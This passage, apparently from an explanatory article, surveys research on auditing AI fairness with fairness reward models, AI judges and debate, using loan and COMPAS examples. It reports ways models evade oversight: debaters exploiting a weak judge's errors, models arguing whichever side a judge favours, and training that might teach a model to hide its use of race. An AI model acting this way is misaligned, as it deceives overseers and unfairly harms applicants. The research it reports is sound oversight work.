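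Proving fairness is harder for language models, partly because of their size. Zhang and colleagues mention a system that uses graphics processors and takes 15 minutes to prove a single output from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, checking 7,600 decisions, as in OATH's audit, would take about 79 days, although several machines could share the work. Personal certificates face a more basic problem with text such as résumés. An algorithm can change the gender box on a loan form, but a résumé can reveal gender through a name, a hobby or a college. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two résumés.

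Some parts of a fairness claim aren't calculations. No proof can establish that a lender ought to ignore an applicant's address, that a police record is accurate, or that finding errors elsewhere justifies a needless investigation. A company has to support these claims with outside evidence and argument, and the overseer has to judge whether the argument is good.

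## Debate and AI judges: convincing another AI

The overseer weighing such an argument may be an AI judge, a model that assesses another system's answer, argument or decision. A lender that makes thousands of decisions a day can afford to have a model, but not a person, read the reasoning behind each one.

### Scoring another model's reasoning

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, built an AI judge for a common technique in which a language model reasons through the same case many times and the majority answer wins. Voting tends to make answers more accurate, but it doesn't remove a stereotype that most of the chains of thought share. Their Fairness Reward Model gives more weight to answers that came from fairer reasoning:

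1. Four Llama models answered 4,395 questions from a test of social bias, many times each. One question describes a Muslim and a Hindu fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks which of them may have just been out for a run. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks one of them is probably relying on a stereotype.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the resulting 255,000 steps of reasoning and labelled 79% of them unbiased and the rest biased.
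3. Hall and colleagues trained a small model to predict these labels. It gives any step of reasoning a score between 0 and 1.
4. For a new case, a language model writes 32 chains of thought. The Fairness Reward Model scores each step, and a chain's score is the average over its steps.
5. The chains vote, and each vote has a weight proportional to exp(score/τ). A lower τ gives fairness more influence over the result.

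In one case from the COMPAS data, a chain of reasoning that treated race as neutral predicted low risk and scored 0.931 for fairness. Another cited higher reoffending rates among Black men, predicted high risk and scored 0.699. Hall and colleagues mostly set τ to 0.2, so the fairer chain's vote counted about 3.2 times as much as the other's.

The labels are the weak point. Three of the researchers each labelled a random sample of 100 steps. They agreed with one another 88% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 75% of the time, which Hall and colleagues call substantial agreement. But two labellers who each picked 79% of steps at random to call unbiased would agree 67% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers scored 0.61 with one another and only 0.23 with GPT-4o-mini. The model often called a step biased just because the step named a group, and it missed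 biases that were only implied.

The trained model still reduced unfairness on three tasks it had not seen. When a Llama model predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, with no significant loss of accuracy. When the task was to decide which online comments to remove, gaps between comments that mentioned different religions or sexual orientations shrank by up to 40%, and accuracy rose by about four percentage points. When the task was to guess people's occupations from their biographies, gender gaps narrowed by more than 20%. These gains are better evidence than the labels, because Hall and colleagues measured them in the decisions, not the reasoning. They used equal error rates as their standard, as ProPublica had, and did not check calibration.

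### When the reasoning leaves out the cause

The Fairness Reward Model scores only the text of a reasoning chain, so two chains that discuss only income and debt will get similar scores even if religion caused their different conclusions, as it seems to have done in some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that their model is less likely to detect biases that are visible only in statistical patterns. A high score is therefore weak evidence against an unverbalized bias.

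The model can also penalise openness. In another COMPAS case, one chain mentioned that Black defendants reoffend more often, then based its decision on the man's short criminal record. A second chain used his race in its risk assessment. They scored 0.744 and 0.745. A chain that used race without mentioning it would probably have scored higher than both. Hall and colleagues suggest that developers could use these scores as a reward in training, but that might teach a model to stop mentioning race while still using it.

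### How debate works

An AI judge that can't find what is missing from an argument could get help from a second AI that has a reason to look for it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know much less than they do, decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses. One of the paper's sample questions is whether to interview an applicant called Eve, given her résumé.

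The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, AIs that train by debating each other should learn that honesty wins. Irving and colleagues meant the judge to be a person, but later researchers often used a weaker AI.

Debates can be short even when the subject is huge, because each side attacks only the weakest point in the other's case. Suppose a lender's AI claims that the lender approved 41,000 of 100,000 women. The judge can't read every file, so the opposing AI asks for separate totals for the first 50,000 women and the rest. If the overall figure is false, at least one of the two totals must be false, and the opponent asks the lender's AI to split a half with a false total again. After at most 17 splits, the two AIs disagree about a single woman, and the judge opens her file. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for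 counting prime numbers.

But the judge must be able to trust the file. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. A lender could meet this condition by cryptographically committing to its records before the debate, as long as the records were accurate.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports only one experiment with AI debaters, which used images of handwritten digits. A simple program that saw six random pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest AI and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels the program saw, and each had to commit to a digit beforehand, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

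### A loan refusal in debate

Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan to a woman who earns €44,000, and the AI defending the decision points out that repayments would take 38% of her income. The opposing AI searches the lender's files and finds that the lender approved a man with the same income, although repayments would take 39% of it. The defender replies that he has been in his job for twelve years and she has been in hers for eight months. The opponent then finds that the lender approved a second man, whose finances matched the woman's, when he had been in his job for six months.

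The judge doesn't need to understand the lender's model to follow this. It has to open three files and check a few numbers.

But an able opponent could also win this debate against a fair lender. If the lender has 10,000 pairs of nearly identical men and women, and chance produces different decisions in 2% of them, about 100 pairs will favour the man and 100 the woman. The opponent needs to show only one pair that favours the man. The defender should be able to answer with pairs that favour the woman, and the judge should ask how many there are of each. If 150 pairs favour the man and 50 favour the woman, chance is not a plausible explanation. The two sides can settle a dispute about these counts by splitting the files, as before.

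### Debate and the single persuasive adviser

The early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. A loan officer who reads a recommendation and the reasons for it is also in that position.

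*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and a single adviser on questions about science fiction stories. The debaters and advisers could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Each question had two possible answers, and the adviser argued for the wrong one half the time.

| Judges | Correct with no help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
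|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 drafts and choosing the one most likely to convince the judge. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was, because the advisers improved most at defending wrong answers and nobody contradicted them. A company that tests several refusal letters and sends the most convincing one is likewise making a single adviser more persuasive, with nobody arguing the other side.

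These results depended on a tool that confirmed whether a quotation came from the story. Without it, Khan and colleagues warn, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. For a loan, the equivalent tool would confirm whether the approved man exists.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using only AI judges. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, it usually brought little or no benefit, and the weakest judge did better without it.

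An adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a weak comparison for debate, so Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers who defended the answer they would have chosen themselves. These advisers were right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were about as likely to believe them when they were wrong as when they were right. With a debate, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. A lender's own AI is this kind of adviser, since it would normally defend whatever decision the lender's software had made.

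### Results with newer models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer clearly helped the judge in three of five combinations of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge, and made no difference in the other two.

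Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. One of the judges that didn't benefit was gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model. It did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It mostly summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony. A judge like this would repeat the opponent's claim that a man with the same finances was approved, without opening his file. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but both conditions are easy to test before relying on a judge.

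Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing. Further rounds may help in lending, because a lender's reply can reveal a real difference between two applicants, whereas a program that fails on some input is wrong whatever its author replies.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while a single adviser didn't help. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because guessing at the end would also have raised accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, and that many people guessing would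 score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time. However, another group who read debates before discussing them as a panel reached 63%, so the debates probably did help.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The same debates can help one judge and mislead another, so a lender could choose the judge that suits it.

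### Contested questions and contested standards

All of these questions had known answers, but disputes about fairness only partly do. Records can show whether the lender approved men with the same finances, and how many, but not whether it was entitled to treat job tenure as a relevant difference.

Debate seems to help people judge some facts they feel strongly about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved accuracy on disputed COVID-19 claims by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics. Debate might likewise help a judge with strong opinions about discrimination accept an unwelcome fact about a lender, although the sceptics gained less despite having more to correct.

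Nobody can calculate a judge's accuracy in the same way on moral questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied the debaters instead. They gave four models subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and recorded which side each model took when nobody was trying to persuade it. They then described a judge who would disagree with the model, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice, and let the model choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the judge's side. A lender's AI that behaved like this would defend its decisions by citing calibration or equal error rates, depending on which the judge preferred.

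The models were also more persuasive when they argued for what they had originally believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The effect is also worrying for moral questions, because it would favour a model's beliefs whether or not they were right. If two copies of a model debate whether lenders may use applicants' addresses, and the model already thinks they may, that side starts with an advantage. However, when another AI compared the written arguments, it rated those that went against the model's own beliefs as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. The rated quality of an argument was therefore a poor guide to whether it would win.

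Debate has a more basic limit when both sides are telling the truth. In the COMPAS dispute, one AI could argue Northpointe's case and the other ProPublica's, and neither could win by exposing a lie. The judge would have to rely on whatever preference between the two standards of fairness it picked up in training. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could easily believe debate can settle whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, yet doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

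A debate can still help people choose a standard by revealing its consequences, such as the unequal risks that Amsterdam's standard allowed for blameless applicants. But a judge's verdict on which standard is right would show only that one side had persuaded the judge. It is safer for a court, legislature or elected council to choose the standard first, and for the AIs then to debate whether the lender met it.

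### Order, length and style

AI judges also respond to things unrelated to who is right. Khan and colleagues found strong biases towards answers in a particular position and towards longer arguments, so they had the judges assess each debate twice, with the order reversed, and set strict word limits. Kenton and colleagues found that position often mattered more in debates than in their other formats. They also suspected that judges from Google's Gemini family underrated arguments by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, perhaps because models prefer text like their own.

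Having the last word may also help. Carro and colleagues found that it gave a significant advantage in their 2025 experiment on subjective questions, but Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect. The results may differ because the judge could partly work out the answers to most of Kenton and colleagues' questions for itself, so it depended less on whoever spoke last.

People have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length, or by anchoring readers on an early claim. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent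 suspect. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. Their study therefore shows that somebody could use AI judges to find arguments that will sway people, but it doesn't measure how often style sways AI judges.

### Errors that the judge shares

An AI judge that learned from similar data to the lender's model may accept the same bad reasons. Adding more judges doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge approves 90% of fair decisions and 30% of unfair ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise an overseer's confidence that a decision is fair from 70% to about 88%. If three judges with independent errors all approve, the ratio is 27 and confidence rises to about 98%. If the three are copies that always agree, confidence stays at about 88%, even though the lender could truthfully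 report that all three approved.

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests that discussion can make this worse. They set up panels of seven AI judges, told some to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, and let them discuss each debate. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five models, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the improvement may not be due only to the mix of models. Even so, a company that wants its panel's approval to be credible should at least avoid filling the panel with copies of the model under review.

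Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In other research from that year, training by debate led to less of this exploitation than a standard method in which an AI grades the answers. Debate may therefore be better than that method but still unsafe.

### The case for AI judges

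The best argument for AI judges is that they can check much more than people can. For the Fairness Reward Model, the researchers labelled 100 steps each, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 255,000. An AI judge with access to the lender's model could also run paired tests on every applicant's file and find biases that aren't stated in the model's reasoning.

AI judges can be accurate, too. In the experiment on COVID-19 claims, AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

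AI judges can also apply one standard to every file, which a department of loan officers will struggle to do. A mistake in that standard does more harm than one officer's bias because it affects every applicant, but it is also easier to find. Unlike a loan officer, an AI judge can be given the same case a thousand times, in different orders and styles, before a regulator allows a lender to use it.

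None of these debate experiments asked judges whether a lender or employer had discriminated, but researchers could run one that did. They could secretly instruct half of a set of lending models to favour men slightly, then have two AIs debate each model before a judge that doesn't know which half it came from. The ratio of the judge's approval rates for the two halves would give the likelihood ratio of an approval. Researchers should include biases of only a few percentage points, because audits have found biases of that size in real models, and they should repeat the test with debaters trained to win.
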